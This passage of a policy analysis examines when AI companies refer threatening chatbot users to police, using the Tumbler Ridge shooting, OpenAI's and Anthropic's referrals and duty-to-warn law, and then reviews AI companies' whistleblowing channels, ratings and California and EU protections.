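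The insurer's leaked address would meet none of these four definitions, though data protection law might still apply. Most entries in a misuse log also meet none of them, and their only time limits are those in the company's own triage rule.

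## When to report a user to the police

When the insurer gives the police its file on the man who posed as 31 policyholders, it reports something he has already done. A company faces a much harder decision when a user writes about killing people but has not, as far as anyone knows, hurt anybody. The law mostly leaves that decision to the company. If it keeps quiet, people may die in an attack the police could have stopped, but if it reports too readily, armed officers will turn up at the homes of people who were angry, ill or writing fiction.

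### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia. She had been describing scenarios of gun violence for several days, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

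The user opened a second account and went on talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the attack.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to a school in Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students and a teacher, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) gives this breakdown, which explains why news reports appear to conflict. She killed eight people, and reports of nine deaths include her own. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police when the company first flagged the account.

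Nobody knows whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to interview her, look for guns and involve a doctor, but they might have found no crime and closed the case after one visit.

The ban also meant that reviewers who knew her history no longer saw what she wrote. A company that bans someone over possible violence needs to look for that person's next account and attach the old file to it. OpenAI now says that after a ban it may close the user's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones.

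### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints. Both groups accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding the attack.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. In one complaint, the plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", which means they believe it but don't know it first-hand.

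OpenAI disputes this account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part in these decisions. In the part of his statement that Bond quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a report.

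Whether or not the allegations are true, staff debated the case and their leaders made the decision. A company can avoid much of the later argument by naming in advance who decides on referrals to the police, and by recording at the time what the investigators recommended and why anyone overruled them. Investigators who still disagree with the decision also need somewhere else to raise it.

### OpenAI's review process

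Eleven weeks after the shooting, the company set out its procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It has four stages:

1. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other software flag conversations and accounts.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
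3. In a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The post does not include the structured criteria or a time limit for any stage, and it does not identify who makes the final decision.

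OpenAI has hardly changed the wording of its test for reporting users to the police, but it has changed the evidence that reviewers need. Gizmodo described an earlier post in which OpenAI said reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI now calls its criteria flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

Suppose a user asks how long the police take to reach a remote town, mentions that he has got his uncle's rifle back, and drafts a farewell letter to his sister, but names no victim or date. A reviewer who needed all three elements could not refer the case, while one using the flexible criteria could consider these signs together and refer it. The flexible criteria should catch more real threats, but reviewers will also disagree about them more often.

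The word "imminent" remains a problem. Eight months passed between the flag and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, so even a reviewer who was certain an attack would come might have said in June 2025 that it was not imminent. To catch similar cases, OpenAI's reviewers have to read the word loosely, to mean serious enough to need action now, and it is unclear from the published text whether they do.

### From dozens of referrals to hundreds

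The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI staff argued at a meeting for alerting the authorities more often. According to Inshorts' summary of that report, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and its legal team argued for users' privacy. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. At that pace the annual total would be at least 800, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

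The new threshold probably explains part of the increase, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The first is a newspaper's estimate for a typical year, and the second is OpenAI's own count for one quarter. OpenAI has not explained whether it counts users, cases or messages to the police, so a threat reported to two agencies might count twice. As with Anthropic's count of bans, growth in users or better detection could also have raised the figure. Reviewers who remember Tumbler Ridge may also refer more cases, whatever the written threshold is.

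Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company disclosed little else about the referrals. OpenAI did not break them down by country or type of threat, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or report how many led to arrests. It did say that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports.

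One of these concerned a farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. His detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was describing. The other report concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. Even if both referrals prevented violence, we can't tell from two chosen cases how the other referrals turned out.

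OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not listed the figures it will contain. These would be the most useful:

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Referrals by quarter, country and type of threat | Whether the rise is general or comes from one kind of case |
| Cases that reached the in-depth investigation, and the share referred | Whether reviewers now refer cases they would once have closed |
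| What the police found, including weapons, plans or nothing | How often a referral concerned a real danger |
| Injuries, detentions and dropped charges after police visits | What the referrals cost the people involved |
| Attacks by users whom reviewers had considered and not referred | How many threats the process still misses |

Most of these figures will be imperfect, partly because the police don't always tell a company what happened. A visit that persuades someone to abandon an attack may look the same as a visit to someone harmless. Attacks are also so rare that several years could pass before a better threshold visibly affected their number.

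OpenAI could measure the effect of the new threshold more directly by having reviewers reassess a random sample of cases from early 2025 under the new criteria, without telling them the original decisions. If the old criteria led to 4 referrals in the sample and the new ones led to 20, the rule change would account for a fivefold rise in referrals, regardless of any change in the number of users.

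It would then need to know how many of the extra referrals were worthwhile. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the old rule produced 25 referrals a year, of which 5 concerned real threats, and the new one produces 800, of which 40 do. The share of referrals that are correct has fallen from 20% to 5%, but the police now hear about 35 more real threats a year. They also make 740 more unnecessary visits, or about 21 for each additional real threat. With real numbers, people could at least argue about whether that is too many.

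### Anthropic's referrals

Between August and December 2026, journalists reported three cases in which Anthropic had told the authorities about a user of Claude. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the first, based on a San Francisco news site's reporting. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the second, and *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) describes the third.

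| Place | What the user wrote | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | On a Friday afternoon in August, a man claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. | Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. | He said he had been joking. The police had not arrested him by 4 September. |
| Florida | On 26 September, a woman allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. | Software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and Anthropic told law enforcement. | Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September. She said she used AI like a "diary". |
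| South Korea | On 24 November, a man angry at Claude's answers threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. | Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. They traced his internet address and visited on 2 December. | Officers found no explosives and decided that he posed no danger. He said he had been swearing at it as a joke. |

South Korean police confirmed to the news agency AFP that they had gone to look for explosives, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). They had a tactical unit on standby.

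Some of these referrals were slow for emergencies. More than three and a half days passed between the San Francisco message and the call to the police. Outsiders don't know when the software flagged the message or when a person first read it, so the delay could have arisen at either stage. In the Korean case, Moon reports that Anthropic passed on the messages immediately, but it still took eight days for officers to reach the man's door, which would have given a real bomber a week to act. Companies that refer cases through the FBI need to know how long a referral takes to reach the police in other countries, and whether a faster route exists.

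In two of the three cases, the user had threatened Anthropic itself. Any business would call the police about a threat to shoot its chief executive, and the company's staff knew who the target was and could protect the building. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle vague threats against strangers, which is the harder problem. The company also has a conflict of interest when it judges threats against itself, so somebody outside the threatened team should review the decision.

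Anthropic does not appear to publish a threshold. Its privacy policy, as quoted by Constantin, lets it share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That sets out when Anthropic may tell the police, but not when it will. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, complains that outsiders can't find out who decides, how quickly or by what standard, though he does not argue that the company should have stayed silent in the first two cases. OpenAI's published test is vague, but critics can at least compare it with what OpenAI did.

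### The case for a lower threshold

People who want more referrals start from the difference between the two possible mistakes. A needless police visit is usually frightening and embarrassing, while a missed attack can kill several people. Suppose a company thinks an attack would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and that the police would prevent half of the attacks they hear about. A referral is worthwhile when

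chance of an attack × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1

so the company should refer anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of carrying out an attack. If the police would prevent only one attack in twenty, the threshold rises to 2%. The right threshold depends partly on what the police are able to do, which a company's reviewers may know little about.

The company may also be the only one with the evidence. People who plan violence sometimes tell friends or post online, but someone who confides only in a chatbot leaves no other warning.

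Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit that supports this side, if its claims are true. A woman identified as Jane Doe says that OpenAI disabled a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human team restored it the next day, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named people he was targeting. She also says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. The police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. On her account, OpenAI had both his chats and a complaint from someone who knew him, which together would have given reviewers much better evidence than either alone.

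### The case for a higher threshold

At a threshold of 0.2%, up to 499 of every 500 people just above the line would be harmless. A police visit could seriously harm some of them. This weakens the argument for a low threshold, which depends on each visit doing little harm. The OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) records the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He had become attached to a character that ChatGPT played and had threatened OpenAI's staff, and police shot him dead during a violent episode. His father, not OpenAI, had called the police. But a company that looks for violent and delusional conversations will find many users in a similar condition, and the officers who respond to its reports may know nothing about their illness.

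Even without violence, a report can lead to weeks in custody. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Whatever the truth about the farmer, a message can look very different if the reader knows that the chatbot had just suggested the idea, or that the user had been writing a story with it for an hour. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, any signs of illness, and a plain statement of what reviewers don't know.

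The privacy objection goes beyond the few people a company reports, because to find them its software has to scan everyone's conversations and its staff have to read some that turn out to be innocent. The police can also request a user's data without a referral from the company, and these requests are growing quickly. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for the study of internet law, counted 71 government requests to OpenAI in the second half of 2024 and predicted that more agencies would ask once they learned what the company could supply. OpenAI received 309 in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests.

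Prosecutors and litigants already use such records in court. The Washington Post counted at least 12 US cases in two years in which AI conversations served as evidence, according to 林 and 杨 (2026) in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*, a report on the Korean case in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. 林 and 杨 also write that Korean experts worry investigators will search a suspect's whole chat history and take unrelated remarks as signs of a plan.

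If users learn about police referrals, some will stop confiding. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* gives OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI's test for calling the police concerns harm to others, but a frightened person may not know that. If one in a thousand of these users stopped talking about suicide, about 1,200 people a week would be affected, compared with about 15 referrals a week in the third quarter of 2026.

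It is unclear how much people would lose if they stopped confiding in a chatbot. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to direct users in crisis to helplines but admits that the model fails to do so 9% of the time, and several families blame it for a relative's suicide. A person who tells a friend instead may be better off, but someone who tells nobody is probably worse off. People who really intend violence may also learn to keep quiet, or move to a model on their own computer that no company monitors, in which case a lower threshold for reporting would catch fewer of them.

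Neither side has the data to settle where the threshold should be. But a company can also take milder steps than a ban or a call to the police, and set a lower threshold for them. OpenAI has begun to add some. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Parents often know whether there is a gun in the house, which a reviewer can't see, but an alert could make things worse if the parent is the person in danger.

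### The duty to warn in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists have faced a version of this problem for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, California, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later he killed her.

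In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Rules differ in other US states, some of which allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

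The case is a useful comparison because it limits confidentiality without abolishing it. It also shows that a police report may not be enough, since the campus police did hear about Poddar. If a company knows whom a user has threatened, it should ask the police whether anyone has told that person.

The comparison fits badly in other ways. A therapist meets the patient, knows his name and history, and can ask what he meant, whereas a reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger who may have given a false name and may be writing fiction. The therapist can also arrange another session or start a hospital admission, but an AI company can do little except restrict the account or contact somebody else.

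A therapist with 40 patients will rarely hear a serious threat and can consider each one at length. A chatbot company has to screen hundreds of millions of users, and because real threats are so rare, even a very accurate classifier will produce mostly false flags.

The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and courts would have to decide whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users. Chatbot users generally lack the legal privilege that usually protects a patient's conversations with a therapist, and it would be odd to impose a therapist's duties on these companies without giving their users some of that protection.

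The test in a Canadian case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), may suit companies better. The Supreme Court of Canada considered when danger to the public can override lawyer-client confidentiality. It asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of serious injury or death, and whether the danger was imminent. The court accepted that a group can be identifiable even if nobody has named its members, which would cover the pupils of a particular school. It judged imminence by urgency, so a clear threat to kill someone in three years' time could qualify, while a remark in a passing fit of anger usually would not. On that reading, a company could report a user who described a detailed plan for violence next year and not report one who swore at a chatbot because he disliked its answers.

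Research on therapists also bears on whether people would stop confiding. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states that had adopted different rules at different times and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may stop talking about violence, or therapists may avoid patients who might. A comparison of states can't rule out every other cause, and people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist, but the study is some evidence that a duty to report can increase violence.

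### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither Canada nor the United States appears to have a general law that requires a chatbot company to tell the police when a user plans violence. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) found no clear obligation to do so. In September, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticised letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

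Existing laws mostly permit disclosure. The US Stored Communications Act lets service providers give a user's messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Canada's federal privacy law allows disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then inform the person concerned in writing without delay. The new AI laws in California and New York would not have covered Tumbler Ridge. The number of dead and injured was below their threshold for a catastrophic risk, and their definition of such a risk concerns the model's part in causing the harm.

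The rules on sexual images of children are stricter. US law requires online services to report such material once they know about it, but not to search for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Legislators could write a similar rule for threats of violence, but threats are much harder to recognise than known images. If companies faced fines for missing a threat, they would probably report almost anything. If they had to report only what their staff had read, they might have staff read less. A US law that forced companies to search private conversations could also fail in court, because judges might treat the companies as agents of the government and require a warrant.

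The courts may create a duty before any legislature does. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs persuade a court that OpenAI owed them reasonable care once its staff had read the conversations, other AI companies may later have to defend their own decisions not to call the police. The law on users' threats is also unsettled. Florida makes it a felony to threaten a mass shooting in writing, and prosecutors there have applied that law to a conversation with Claude. In South Korea, the police were still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot could be a crime.

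## Channels for staff who believe a safety decision is wrong

The insurer's engineer, who objected to launching the assistant before the privacy review was finished, would normally take her concern to her manager. But he made the decision, and if he has already promised the board a launch date, he has a reason to find her unconvincing. He might summarise her three pages as "some remaining privacy questions" and sincerely believe he has passed the warning on.

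A second route lets her go round him. To be worth using, it needs five things.

Staff can stay anonymous and still have a conversation with reviewers. A web portal can give each person who reports a concern a case number and a password, so that reviewers can post questions and the person can answer them without giving a name. If someone sends a one-way note that mentions a test, reviewers can't ask which test they mean.

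Staff who believe a safety decision is wrong need to be able to report it to someone who did not make the decision and does not depend on the person who did. A compliance officer who reports to the chief executive can fairly handle a complaint about a product manager, but not one about the chief executive, so some cases have to go to the board.

A channel for challenging safety decisions needs a deadline for replies, and setting a fixed number of days may not be enough. If an AI assistant launches on Monday, a careful answer three weeks later comes too late to affect the launch. The answer should explain what the reviewers decided and why, so that the person who raised the concern can tell whether anyone considered it.

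Finally, she needs protection from retaliation, including dismissal and quieter measures such as being dropped from meetings. Anonymity helps protect her, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove, because an employee usually has to show that her employer knew she had made a report. A dated receipt, like the strip that NASA returns to pilots, would at least prove that she made her report before she was punished.

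### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI first published a policy for staff concerns in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down when the press reported it.

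The current version appears to be OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January 2026, which the company's website still presented as current in July. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it divides their concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law or a company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

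| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to raise it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion where possible, otherwise Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| News of progress | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A message when the review ends, with no stated deadline |
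| What reviewers ask | Did someone break a law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with sufficient information? |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Possible results | Discipline, or changes to policies and processes | No further action, or a referral to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |

An objection like the engineer's therefore gets the weaker process. OpenAI's reason is that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context, so the people working on the product can usually settle it best through discussion. That is often true, but it doesn't explain why Compliance couldn't also acknowledge safety concerns within two days.

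The line between the two tracks is also hard to apply. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. An employee who finds that a team skipped a required test may not know whether it did so on purpose. The policy gives her a small incentive to accuse a colleague of doing so deliberately, because she can expect a reply within two days only if she alleges intent.

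Reviewers on the safety track examine how people made a decision more than whether it was right. The track would help the insurer's engineer, because managers who launch before the privacy review ends lack sufficient information. But if the review had warned that the assistant might give out addresses, and the managers had read and discussed the warning and launched anyway, reviewers could close her case without deciding whether she was right. The track would do little for staff who are overruled after a full debate, as OpenAI's investigators allegedly were in the Tumbler Ridge case.

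A compliance officer's review can reasonably be limited to whether a warning reached the right people, leaving aside whether their decision was correct. Somebody has to make the final decision, and a compliance officer is rarely a better judge of a model's dangers than the specialists. The check also addresses a common failure, in which summaries for senior staff leave out the warning's main point.

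The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and sent the company its criticisms. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer and finds that it at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The revision gives the central role to the Compliance team instead of the lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and the executives. It also found no appeal process and no direct route to the board's safety committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome.

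### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a narrower whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It deals with suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer's behaviour go to the company's president. Staff can report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside firm.

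The way for staff to bypass the officer has developed over several versions of the RSP. The first, in September 2023, promised an anonymous way to report breaches and an official contact. The October 2024 version added protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the officer to members of the board. The December 2025 policy names the president to receive these complaints. This fits the earlier promise, because the president, Daniela Amodei, was a board member. But she was also a founder and the chief executive's sister, so an employee who objected to a decision made jointly by the officer and the chief executive might reasonably want to go to someone less close to them.

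The policy does not cover other misconduct or breaches of the law, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. Anthropic lists three channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and the channel for reporting breaches of the RSP. It describes only the last as anonymous.

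A channel for breaches also limits staff to reporting violations of the current rules, and each revision can change what counts as a violation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a review that month found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. An employee who thinks a new rule is too weak has no breach to report if everyone is following it. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern would cover her objection, but OpenAI would have no deadline to answer her.

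Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised to check compliance with its reporting policy through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI calls this a first among leading AI developers, but had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

### Scores for written policies

In January 2026, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies. When the newsletter Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would, neither replied, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

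Outsiders can get some idea of these policies from ratings by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July and November 2025 it scored companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigations, oversight of the system, and rules specific to AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group averages. The last column below shows the score recalculated with all 29 criteria weighted equally.

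| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | November, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, the institute gave 8.35 in July to ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, leaving out the group specific to AI.

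The order of the top three means very little. The AI safety group has four criteria and the channels group has eight, but the two groups have equal weight, so each AI safety criterion counts twice as much as each channels criterion. If all the criteria had equal weight, OpenAI would rank first and Google second. The gap between the top three and the rest remains under either method.

Google's score more than tripled in four months, mostly because its average for AI safety rules rose from 0.5 to 9. Yet in November the Future of Life Institute gave Google only 2 out of 10 for how easily people can find its whistleblower policy. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included a company survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing, and Google may have earned many of its points through its answers. This would also explain why the institute's president, Max Tegmark, praised Google for being open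 about its policy (Fortune, 2025), although AIWI counts that policy as unpublished. The same article reported that Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not answer the survey, so Meta's low score may partly reflect missing evidence.

Some score changes are hard to attribute to the companies. xAI's average for AI safety rules fell from 6 to 0 over the same four months. Meta got full marks in July for acknowledging reports within seven days and none in November. A change in the evidence, or in how the scorers read it, seems at least as likely as a rewritten policy at either company.

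The November scores also predate both new policies. At that time, no company scored any points for prompt acknowledgement. OpenAI's two-day target would presumably earn it some now, but only for reports of misconduct.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, graded nine companies on governance and accountability. The highest grade was a B, and four companies got an F. These grades cover governance as a whole, so readers can't compare them with the 2025 scores for whistleblowing policies.

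Even a perfect score for a written policy would not show that the channel works. A company can promise anonymity and then work out who wrote a report, or promise protection and then give the reporter dull assignments. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to publish these policies, lists better evidence: how many reports arrive, what happens to them, how many reporters complain of retaliation or leave, and whether staff trust the system. The appeal cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, but it found no major AI company that published figures on how well its own system worked.

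The limited evidence about staff is discouraging. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's system or did not understand it. One former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful. A company could get better evidence by surveying all its staff anonymously, or by having an auditor submit test reports and time the replies.

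### What California requires

For the largest developers, an anonymous channel is no longer optional in California. SB 53, which sets the state's deadlines for incident reports, also added rules on staff concerns to its Labor Code. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must:

- provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports;
- send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and on any action taken;
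- share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

Smaller frontier developers do not need such a process, but no frontier developer may punish a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. All must tell the relevant staff about their rights. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard helps employees with the hardest part of a retaliation case, proving the employer's motive.

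AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors, the notice of rights or a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things in practice. But it sets no deadline for safety concerns, and an employee who reads only the policy would not know that the law may entitle her to monthly updates on a concern she raises.

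The law protects few people and few concerns. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and employees in other roles, such as design or sales, have to rely on other laws if they see something alarming. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed a year earlier, defined employees more broadly, according to Transformer. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. OpenAI's policy covers more people than the law does, because it opens the anonymous line to everyone who works for the company.

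A protected report must also concern either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and the law's high threshold for such a risk applies here too. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that would probably not qualify. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Danger to individual children is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so the law's favourable rule on proof would probably not help her.

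### Routes outside the company

An employee covered by SB 53 can take a protected concern to California's Attorney General or a federal authority instead of her employer. OpenAI's policy links to the Attorney General's hotline and states that staff may contact an authority without first informing the company. An older California law protects other employees in the state who report suspected legal violations to a public authority.

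In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill from May 2025, would protect staff at AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues favour the "substantial and specific" standard and note that federal law has used it for government employees for decades.

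EU law covers more people but, like most US laws, protects only reports about breaches of law. Under a 2019 directive, companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants, all of whom can go directly to a public authority. In November 2025 the EU opened an online tool for confidential reports about breaches of the AI Act, and the directive has protected people who report such breaches since 2 August 2026.

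The biggest difference concerns disclosures to the press. In the EU, someone who speaks publicly can keep her legal protection if she first reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. OpenAI sets out these exceptions in an appendix for its European staff. If engineers in Dublin and San Francisco gave a journalist the same document, the law might protect only the one in Dublin.

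### Whose interests an internal channel serves

Companies have several reasons for wanting staff to raise concerns internally. Colleagues can explain a test result that an outsider would misread, and they can stop a launch faster than a regulator can. Executives also fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that the company will become impossible to run if staff take every disagreement they lose to the press. OpenAI (2026) also cites national security, and forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, citing the risk to trade secrets.

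Some evidence supports internal channels. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Good management might explain both the higher number of reports and the lower penalties, but the finding is at least evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign.

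Critics reply that the channel belongs to the company, which can use it to find out who is unhappy and prepare its defence. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels. It warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass it on to the government. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer.

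The critics' most striking number is that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. On its own this shows little, because most people report internally first. Among those who received awards from the commission in 2021, about 75% had done so. If that were the share among all whistleblowers, the risk of retaliation for those who started inside would be

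(95 / 75) ÷ (5 / 25) ≈ 6.3

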